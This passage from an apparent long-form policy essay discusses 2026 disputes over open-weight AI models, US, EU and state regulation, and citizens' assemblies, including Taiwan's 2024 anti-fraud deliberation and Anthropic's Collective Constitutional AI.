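The three companies with the strongest closed models did not sign the letter at first. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic shared concerns about open weights. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, suggested that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By 27 July, PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that had not signed.

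Amodei replied that day in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good." He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government would train a powerful model in secret. He added that it would not stop criminals either, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

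He asked instead for tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought testing would have to include China to be effective, and that this might be possible. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a defence could take years to produce.

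Constantin sees a contradiction between Anthropic's refusal to sign and its protest in June, when it argued that Fable 5's abilities were widely available elsewhere. But Anthropic could say, without contradicting itself, that a test should compare a model with existing alternatives and should apply to every capable model.

In a Techdirt post, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of trying to ban everything that makes open models good. He considers distillation a form of learning and finds complaints about it hypocritical, because Anthropic had built a library of pirated books and paid a large settlement to authors. He also doubts that Moonshot had time to build Kimi K3 from Fable 5. The dates partly support him. Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 appeared, which seems too short to build such a model around its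 outputs, although Moonshot could have used some of them late in training.

Masnick's accusation is fairest about distillation and chips, because restrictions on these would slow the developers that publish the best open models. It is less fair about testing, which Amodei wants for closed models as well. But the same test could affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose an open model and an equally capable closed one can both help an amateur make a pathogen, and both have filters to stop this. The closed model's developer could pass by showing that the filters work on its own servers, but the open model's developer could not, because users can remove the filters. For the most dangerous models, mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on open release, though only for those that fail the test.

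### The unpublished testing framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework required by the June order in early August and showed it to technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three anonymous sources, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. It would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because those models were still more capable than open ones.

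That is a reasonable way to save effort while open models are behind, but a poor permanent rule, because a review before release is especially valuable when the release can't be undone. A supporter of open models argues in Tech Policy Press that banning them would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

The administration seems to have reconsidered within about ten days. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, describes a plan to include open models once they reach frontier capabilities. This rule would be better because it depends on what a model can do. However, participation would still be voluntary, and Moonshot would have little reason to give the National Security Agency a month's access to its next model.

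Nobody outside the process can check which version the government adopted. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn what officials fear. That reason does not justify hiding who must take the tests, how long a review lasts or what happens when a company disagrees with the result.

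### Why critics call this licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In a licensing system, the government decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it early and when the public may buy it. Conner thinks the administration now does all of this for the most capable models. It removed Fable 5 from the market, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and, according to an Axios report he cites, gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. In his view, these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did.

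Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) refers to a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would create an involuntary approval system. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that he had wondered if Anthropic was a special case until he learnt that GPT-5.6 was also waiting for the government.

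Conner calls the withdrawal of Fable 5 a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create licensing, but legally it may not be one. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and another provision leaves agencies' existing powers intact, which would include the Commerce Department's power over exports. The promise was therefore much narrower than it sounded. This strengthens Conner's practical point, because a developer that declines a voluntary review has no assurance that officials will not use another law against it.

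The evidence is limited because the government is known to have withdrawn only one company's models, and OpenAI might have accepted a short delay to preserve good relations even without that example. But believing that retaliation is possible can be enough to deter a company from refusing.

An informal system can be worse than an official one in some respects. A licensing law would normally give an applicant written criteria, a deadline and a right to go to court. A company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge. Conner also warns, without claiming that either has happened, that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or favour a developer in which the president's family had invested.

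Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the withdrawal was partly punishment. The public record does not settle whether it was. The suspicion would be easier to dismiss if officials had published the evidence they relied on.

Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a release. He proposes that Congress let it restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses the decision, a court can review it, and Congress can overturn it. This is close to what Anthropic requested in June.

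### What export controls cannot do

The directive of 12 June worked quickly because every copy of Fable 5 that the public used was on servers Anthropic could control. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right points.

Suppose Larch AI, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, publishes its weights on Monday. A student in Brazil and a criminal group in Russia download the model on Tuesday, and Larch receives the same directive on Friday. The student and the group can copy the model again without contacting Larch, so the government has no later transaction for which it could require Larch to seek a licence.

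Officials may not have the legal authority to intervene before Monday, because American export rules generally exclude published technology and software. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. A new rule could require permission before publication, but it would face free speech objections to prior restraint.

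Export controls are even less useful against a model that a foreign company has trained abroad. The United States can make it harder for Moonshot to buy advanced chips, and American developers can watch for customers who collect outputs for distillation. These measures may delay the next Kimi model, but they cannot undo the release of Kimi K3.

### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks) without permission, but the AI Act sets binding rules. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

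Developers of open-source models are exempt from providing the two kinds of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It need not publish the training data or code, so the exemption is broader than some definitions of open source. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that require large companies to ask for separate permission, so some open-weight models do not qualify.

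The exemption ends when a model poses a systemic risk, broadly a risk of serious harm across the EU that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

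Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took an estimated 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than a third of the threshold, although Kimi K2 was the more capable model in most respects. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users. It will need to do this more often if developers keep finding ways to train with less compute.

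The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight developers have the same duties, though protecting weights from theft makes little sense after they are published. The duty to reduce risks matters more, because if tests show that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, the developer will find it hard to argue that safeguards users can remove are enough.

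Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power resembles the one the US government used against Fable 5, but the Act sets out the grounds for using it, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A recall of open weights has the same limits as an American export order.

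### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes disclosure duties instead of banning unreasonably risky releases, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have done. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the same estimate as before, Llama 3.1 405B would be below the compute threshold.

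A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and how the results affect its decision to release a model. It must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Publishing weights counts as a release under the law, so a large developer cannot avoid these duties by giving its model away.

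State officials cannot stop a release merely because they think the model is too dangerous. But if a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. A company therefore breaks the law if it promises not to release a model above a certain level of risk and then releases one. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company can weaken its framework too, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

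New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

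Lotz reports that Washington is still debating whether federal law should override state rules like these. Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. His proposals include testing, audits and evaluators inside the companies with employee-level access. If a federal law replaced the state rules with weaker ones, American developers would depend more on unpublished agreements with the White House.

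## What a citizens' assembly could decide about release

Companies and officials decide which models the public may have, and the people who would suffer from a bad choice have no direct say. A citizens' assembly could give them one. Organisers draw members by lot so that the group reflects a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. "Democratising AI" has several meanings, and some developers might argue that they have already done it by publishing their weights.

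### Four meanings of democratising AI

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that companies mean by the term. Democratising use means making AI available to more people. Democratising development means helping more people build and adapt it. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers helped build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means distributing them more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a set share of the world's economic output. If that share were 1%, the threshold would now be more than $1 trillion. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about how AI is used, developed and shared.

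Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for others to use and develop the model, but it doesn't give them a say in whether to publish. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended his company's release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world." But Stability AI was also unelected, and it made a permanent choice on everyone's behalf. Mostaque has a point about later decisions, because anyone with a copy can set their own rules for it, but people who wanted the model to stay closed can no longer have that.

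The four aims can also conflict. If the public would rather restrict a model, democratic governance means that fewer people can use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which few people need and someone could use to find new poisons. A few approved researchers could run it while everyone benefited from the medicines. They conclude that governance comes first, since wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it. They also conclude that companies that mean only wider access should use that term.

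Researchers also use "democratisation" loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, a 2024 study of machine-learning papers, found that 59% did not explain how democratisation would happen and 75% did not state its purpose. Among those that did, the purpose was mostly to give more people access without requiring expertise.

### The argument for deliberation

The argument for giving an assembly a part in release decisions has four premises:

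1. Releasing a capable model imposes risks on people who did not agree to them.
2. The choice depends on values as well as facts.
3. Ordinary citizens can weigh those values once they are informed.
4. Their judgement makes the decision more legitimate.

A released model can harm people who never agreed to its release, such as patients in a hospital that hackers attack with it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for deciding something democratically is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. One of its examples is the choice of safety thresholds for releasing models. Nobody can opt out of a stranger's cyberattack, which weakens some libertarians' objection that people should decide for themselves how to use AI.

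Withholding a model also affects people who did not agree to it, such as hospital staff who could have used the model to find and repair flaws. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to involve the public, but not to keep models closed.

It is also unclear which public to involve, since anyone in the world can download the weights or suffer from their misuse. An assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have about 35 members from India and China combined, four from the United States and perhaps one from Britain. It might reach a very different decision from 100 Americans. A national assembly is easier to organise, and there is a government to carry out its advice, but it leaves out most of the people at risk. For an American developer, the most practical start may be a national assembly that hears witnesses from abroad, though those witnesses would have no vote.

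### Facts, values and secrets

The choice involves values, so people could disagree about it even if experts agreed on all the facts, and more testing would not settle that disagreement. Suppose that publishing the weights of a new model from Larch AI, the imaginary developer, would save 15 lives a year through better diagnosis in poor clinics. It would also create a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That risk amounts to ten deaths a year on average, so publishing would save five lives a year overall. Someone could still oppose publishing because the victims of the attack would not be the people who benefited, or because a single disaster can do more damage to a society than the same number of scattered deaths. Someone else could reply that the clinics' patients matter just as much.

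In practice the experts would also disagree about the 1%, and an assembly could not improve their estimate. Critics who say AI is too technical for ordinary citizens are therefore right about the estimate, but citizens can still judge the trade-off. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, similarly argues in its *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that experts can say what is possible but the public has to say what is desirable. However, experts' technical findings can already include judgements about what is desirable. A tester who calls a model dangerous only if it helps an amateur with most of the steps towards a weapon has already judged how much risk is acceptable, and assembly members can question that judgement only if someone points it out.

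An assembly would cost more than an opinion poll, but it gives its members time to learn. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people might judge different proposals. Ovadya and colleagues sketch a British assembly on the risks of AI persuasion, in which 100 people would spend 60 hours over six full days and four evenings. They say that earlier assemblies made informed decisions on similarly complex problems.

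Secrecy limits what the members can learn, because it would be dangerous to show 100 people from the public how a model helps to make a pathogen, and developers will want to protect trade secrets. The members could instead read a summary of the test results, such as a rise in amateurs' success at a laboratory task from 5% to 20% with the model's help. That is enough for a judgement about acceptable risk if the members can trust the summary's author, so an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid would be a poor choice to write it.

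Industry influence is a more serious problem because the developer has most of the information. DemNext reports that Chwalisz has criticized AI companies' public consultations because the companies set the agenda, often exclude the most important questions, and are not bound by the public's advice. Chwalisz also objects that some consultations took place only online or filtered out people who knew nothing about AI. Larch could ask an assembly how to explain its release to the public without asking whether to go ahead with it.

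An independent organiser would help, especially if the members could call their own witnesses and change the question. Ovadya and colleagues favour having a third party run the process. But an organiser that hopes for another contract from Larch has a reason to please it, so someone other than Larch should ideally fund the assembly.

### Legitimacy and speed

Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as people's acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result. They think members chosen by lot have a better claim to legitimacy than volunteers who answer an open consultation. But most people would never attend the assembly and might not hear of it, so they would have to trust 100 strangers they did not elect.

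Elected legislators already have the job of deciding which risks a society accepts, and voters can remove them. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their models and can act faster than legislators, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are not very democratic. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that relying on existing institutions would require few new structures, but warn that these institutions can get stuck in old political disputes. Legislatures also rarely decide on individual models, and in the United States executives and officials make those decisions.

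These replies show that legislatures leave a gap, but not that an assembly may fill it on its own authority. An assembly would have a stronger claim to fill it if a legislature created it, defined its powers and could overrule it in a public vote.

Assemblies are slow. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Recruiting members and preparing evidence also take time. Since the best open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a rival could publish an equivalent of Larch's model before an assembly had finished discussing it.

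Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better methods, including AI tools that summarise opinions and look for common ground. Several of them work for organisations that develop or run such processes, so their optimism is unsurprising. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also favours these tools but is more cautious. It finds that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably elsewhere. Using Larch's own model to summarise a debate about Larch would also create a conflict of interest. For now, ruling on one model against a deadline is a poor use of a new assembly.

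### The Democracy Levels

A company can claim to have consulted the public whether it obeyed an assembly or ignored it. The Democracy Levels, a framework from Ovadya and colleagues, make such claims easier to compare by measuring how much power the company has handed over. The idea comes partly from the levels used for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine.

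The framework divides power over a decision into five roles: informing the decision, specifying it in enough detail to carry out, making it binding, starting the process automatically, and deciding how the process itself works, which Ovadya and colleagues call metagovernance. At level 0 the company keeps all five, and each higher level transfers one more.

Suppose Larch's model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. An assembly could conclude that Larch should give hospitals hosted access for six months before publishing the weights.

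| Level | What the assembly gains | What happens to Larch's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Larch never calls an assembly, and its board decides alone |
| 1 | It informs the decision | Larch chooses the question, hears the advice and may wait six months, three weeks or not at all |
| 2 | It specifies the decision | Larch follows the assembly's written plan unless it amends or vetoes the plan under rules fixed beforehand |
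| 3 | Its decision is binding | Larch must wait, unless an agreed procedure finds the plan illegal or technically impossible |
| 4 | It meets automatically | Any model that crosses an agreed hacking threshold triggers an assembly, whether or not Larch wants one |
| 5 | It shares control of the process | Democratic bodies that check one another set the threshold and decide when and how assemblies meet |

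At level 1, Larch can do what it had already planned, whatever the assembly recommends. At level 2, it must openly reject the assembly's plan to do so, a modest legal change that could have a large practical effect. Level 4 matters because a company that chooses when to consult the public will tend to do so when it expects a convenient answer.

Level 3 is the hardest to make credible. A new board could break the old board's promise, and a government could override it, as the US government overrode Anthropic's decision to offer Fable 5. Larch could write the promise into its corporate charter, or a legislature could make it law.

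A higher level is not always better, because a company that binds itself to a badly run process may have to carry out a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board makes regular, binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess how good the process is, whether the company can carry out the result, and whether the public trusts it.

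The levels also don't reflect that publishing weights is permanent. A sensible arrangement might make a decision to withhold binding, as at level 3, while letting Larch or a safety regulator veto a decision to publish, as at level 2. The framework permits this, since different decisions can have different levels and a binding decision can expire after two years or when a model passes a particular test.

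### Dividing the work

An assembly is best suited to setting limits before any developer has a particular model to release, when speed, secrecy and expertise are much smaller problems. It could decide how much added risk is acceptable, what evidence a developer must provide and who should get early access to make repairs. These decisions require judgements about values, and members can make them without rushing or seeing secret details. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did something comparable when it turned a long-term emissions target into specific proposals while considering who should bear the costs.

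Someone has to turn the assembly's words into tests, and a limit such as "no substantial help to amateurs" could become strict or lenient depending on what the engineers measure. The organisers could check the tests by describing several imaginary models to the members, showing them which ones would pass, and asking if those results match what they meant.

Specialists should handle technical diagnosis, which means finding out what a model can do or why a safeguard failed. For example, checking whether the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 gave attackers anything new required quick tests on material that might itself help an attacker, and an assembly would only have delayed them.

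Officials also have to choose the response to an emergency, because they may have only hours, but an assembly can help set limits on their power beforehand. It might recommend letting officials suspend a hosted model for ten days, after which they must give the developer their reasons and persuade a judge to extend the suspension. Under that rule, the government could still have stopped access to Fable 5 on 12 June, but it could not have kept the model offline for nearly three weeks without explaining its concerns. Officials cannot suspend published weights, so for open models most of the protection has to come from limits set in advance.

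An assembly is again well suited to reviewing afterwards whether a company or an official acted legitimately. By then the deadline has passed, specialists have established what happened, and the members can judge it against limits that other citizens helped to set. If criminals use a published model in a terrible attack, the release will look reckless even if the evidence at the time supported it, so the members should begin with what the developer knew when it decided. Their review can lead to better limits for the next model. A court might also treat a breach of the limits as evidence of negligence.

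### Five templates for global deliberation

A national assembly leaves out most of the people whom a release affects. In mid-2024 Tim Davies of Connected by Data, an organisation that promotes public participation in decisions about data and AI, held interviews and workshops on how to include them. His *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five templates. If organisers used these templates for questions about model release, the template they chose would determine who had to act on the result.

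| Template | Possible use for release decisions | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review of AI summits and scientific reports | Citizens examine the latest findings on open-weight models and respond to them | Summit hosts, the governments attending and the reports' authors |
| An independent global assembly | People drawn from the whole world recommend common limits on release | Governments and developers, which would have no duty to listen unless they had agreed to one |
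| Distributed dialogues around the world | Groups in many countries discuss the same question locally | Local and national authorities, once someone has combined the results |
| A technology-enabled collective intelligence process | Large numbers of people propose and rate rules online | The company or agency that commissioned it |
| AI topics in other deliberative processes | An assembly on health also considers open medical models | The body that already receives that assembly's advice |

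A review of summits is probably the easiest to arrange because the governments are already meeting, but citizens would react to an agenda that others had set. Distributed dialogues could reach people who would never travel to a global assembly. Their results are hard to combine, though. If 30 countries' dialogues favour a delay and 20 oppose it, counting each country equally gives Iceland as much weight as India. An online process can include even more people, but it excludes those without a good internet connection. Adding AI to an existing assembly saves money and uses an established route to officials, but it leaves less time for the assembly's main subject.

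In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue for a global assembly independent of AI companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a hare. Similarly, a company or country might prefer that everyone slow down, but race ahead because it expects its rivals to.

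Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance, which requires both verification and a witness every side believes. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems much like employees have. But Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators the companies engage, using risk thresholds the companies define, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

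The proposal addresses mistrust between rivals well, but it works only if they would prefer to slow down together. A government that wants above all to win the race will not stop, even if it trusts the others to do so. The assembly's independence is also a weakness, because no government or company would have to obey it. Its members would still depend on technical inspectors to find out whether a laboratory was keeping its promises.

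*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies et al., 2026) tries to connect public deliberation to existing institutions. It calls on their leaders to create "docking points" where officials must consider citizens' conclusions. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the staff who link them to global meetings, and practitioners would supply reliable evidence for the discussions. The proposal is aimed mainly at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. At the end of July, the campaign group Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for the next UN dialogue.

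Neither the UN dialogue nor the summit can approve or stop a release, so citizens would still have to persuade governments to act on their conclusions. Connecting an assembly to the European Commission might be more useful, because the Commission can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could ask the assembly in advance what level of risk should justify such an order.

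## What public deliberation on AI has achieved

Governments and AI companies have asked the public for advice on AI since 2023. The exercise most relevant to platform liability took place in Taiwan in March 2024, when an assembly of about 450 citizens discussed what large platforms and the government should do about false information made with AI, such as faked celebrities in scam advertisements. Less than four months later, Taiwan's legislature passed a law that makes platforms liable for some victims' losses. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, credits the assembly with the law, but much of it was already in force or planned.

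### Taiwan's 2024 assembly

Police in Taiwan recorded 23,000 to 24,000 fraud cases a year from 2018 to 2021 and many more in 2022 and 2023, according to Li's *Too good to be true*. Nearly a third of the 2023 cases were investment fraud. In a typical case, a famous person appeared to offer share tips on Facebook, and victims who responded joined a private chat group. They saw small profits at first, paid in a larger sum and never heard from the scammers again.

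The Ministry of Digital Affairs convened the assembly with a Taiwanese university, a public research institute and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. From these, the organisers chose people to match the population by age, sex and region, and also recruited some digital professionals. On 23 March, 447 people spent an afternoon in 44 online groups. They received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and each group could send questions to a panel of experts.

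The first of the four topics was whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users deal with those threats and raise standards. None was specifically about who should pay when someone is cheated by a fake advertisement.

The assembly was a deliberative poll, a method that measures how discussion changes opinions. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, in this case mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers calculate how far each person moved and test whether the average change is larger than chance would explain:

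t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average change, s is the standard deviation of the changes (how much they vary from person to person) and n is the number of people. A value of t above about 2 or below about −2 is usually considered statistically significant.

In a survey of 436 respondents, average support for testing whether language models meet standards for reliable information rose from 8.14 to 8.19. If we assume a standard deviation of 2, t is about 0.5, so the rise could easily be chance. The ministry also reported the percentage who agreed, but it counted every score from 6 to 10 as agreement, which can hide changes such as a drop from 10 to 6.

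Most of the proposals lost some support during the afternoon but remained very popular:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have the main responsibility for reliable information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should have the main responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms that cause harm by misusing AI should pay substantial fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
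| AI systems that violate the standards should be suspended until reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms for analysing content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The last result is the best evidence that the discussion changed people's minds. An ordinary poll would have found overwhelming support for disclosing algorithms, but a third of that support disappeared after people discussed it. They may have learnt that disclosure could help scammers avoid detection, although the ministry does not explain the change. The first two results are less useful because many participants must have agreed with both. More than 85% gave the main responsibility to platforms, and more than 85% gave it to the government.

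### How much of the law came from the assembly

Tang later described three ideas from the discussion groups. One group wanted platforms to label an advertisement "probably scam" unless a verified person had signed it digitally. Another wanted a platform that carried an unsigned scam to repay the victim's whole loss, and a third wanted the government to slow the connection to services that ignored the rules. In an undated speech, Tang said all three survived a final vote. More than 85% of participants were happy with the package and the rest could live with it, Tang said, and "so, it became law."

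The ministry's report does not mention a vote on such a package, and none of its published survey questions is about repaying victims or slowing down services. Groups could still have proposed these ideas. A few days after the assembly, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang said that participants favoured digital signatures for advertisements. But the 85% figure is close to the results for several separate questions, and is not good evidence that people approved the three ideas together.

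The government was also already working on most of these measures. In 2023 the legislature had amended the securities law to make platforms jointly liable for victims' losses from unlawful investment advertisements. Police rules gave platforms 24 hours after a notice to remove such an advertisement, with a fine of NT$120,000 (about US$4,000) for each violation, according to Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. In the week of the assembly, Tang told American visitors that platforms would have to verify all advertisers that year, as Facebook already did for political ones (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*).

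The Cabinet approved the new bill on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024), and the legislature passed it on 12 July (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024). The table compares the main measures in the resulting Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act with what came before.

| Measure in the Act | Before the assembly | At the assembly |
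|---|---|---|
| Platforms share liability for victims' losses if they fail to act on fraudulent advertisements | Already law for investment advertisements | One group's idea, according to Tang |
| Platforms must verify advertisers | Planned for all advertisements | Favoured by participants, according to Tang |
| Advertisements must disclose AI-generated likenesses of people | Investment advertisements had to identify their sponsors | 89.7% wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content |
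| Officials can slow or block a platform after serious violations | No earlier plan is apparent | One group's idea, according to Tang |

If the assembly added a new measure to the law, it was most likely the power to slow down services or the rule on AI-generated likenesses, rather than platform liability. The Act's platform liability rule is also narrower than the one the group proposed. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that a platform must remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it or receiving an official notice. It must also suspend the advertiser's account and give the police information. A platform that fails to do so may have to compensate victims together with the advertiser, but it is not automatically liable for every unsigned scam. The Act also protects platforms from liability if they suspend an innocent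 user while complying, which gives them a reason to remove too much.

The assembly may have helped the bill pass quickly. Tang told the American visitors that the ministry would use the results to show that people of all parties already wanted the law. This evidence was useful because no party had a majority in the legislature, though an anti-fraud bill might have passed anyway. The assembly's advice was not binding. In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs promised only that the participants' views would provide "important references" for policy. Tang had earlier described the assembly as a way to find out which rules people would accept, which is a more modest description than the later one and much better supported.

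Tang also says that, according to official sources, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% and the problem is "all but solved." Some independent evidence suggests that the law works. The Taipei Times (2025) describes a reporter who tried to place scam advertisements through Meta and found that its system did not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, which both require advertisers to verify their identity. But Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* quotes an official who said, after the law took effect, that 60% to 70% of financial scams came from Facebook advertisements. Tang and the official could both be right if scammers switched from imitating celebrities to other tricks, in which case the law reduced one kind of fraud without solving the wider problem.

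The government has begun to enforce the law, but slowly. In May 2025 it fined Meta NT$1 million, about US$34,000, for not disclosing who was behind two Facebook advertisements. Digital Watch reports that only two of the 15 cases police referred from May onwards had led to fines.

### How Polis finds agreement

Thousands of people cannot hold a conversation the way ten can. Polis, an open-source program, lets a large number of people react to each other's ideas without replying to them directly. Anyone can submit a short statement, and the others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Polis puts people who vote alike near each other on a map and divides the map into groups. It uses only the votes, so it does not need anyone's age or party.

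Polis then looks for statements that every group tends to support. Suppose 100 people vote on rules for scam advertisements, and it finds one group of 60 and another of 40.

| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should repay every victim | 60 of 60 (100%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 74% |
| Platforms should verify every advertiser | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 72% |

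A simple majority vote would rank repayment first. Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for groups in which few people voted. Without that correction, repayment scores 1.00 × 0.35 = 0.35 and verification scores 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53. Verification therefore ranks first, because the larger group's support for repayment does not make up for the smaller group's opposition.

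Polis is a good way to find a compromise, but it favours statements that nobody minds, such as "AI should be safe", which would score extremely well without settling anything. It can also miss a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. Participants cannot answer each other, so nobody has to defend a view.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to involve the public in technology, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans took part. A survey company recruited them to reflect the adult population by age, sex, income and region, but the organisers also screened for some familiarity with AI so that participants would understand the task. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes.

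The organisers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and turned the popular statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. About half of it overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The organisers left out statements on which the two opinion groups disagreed, including those about whether an AI system should put the common good before individual liberty.

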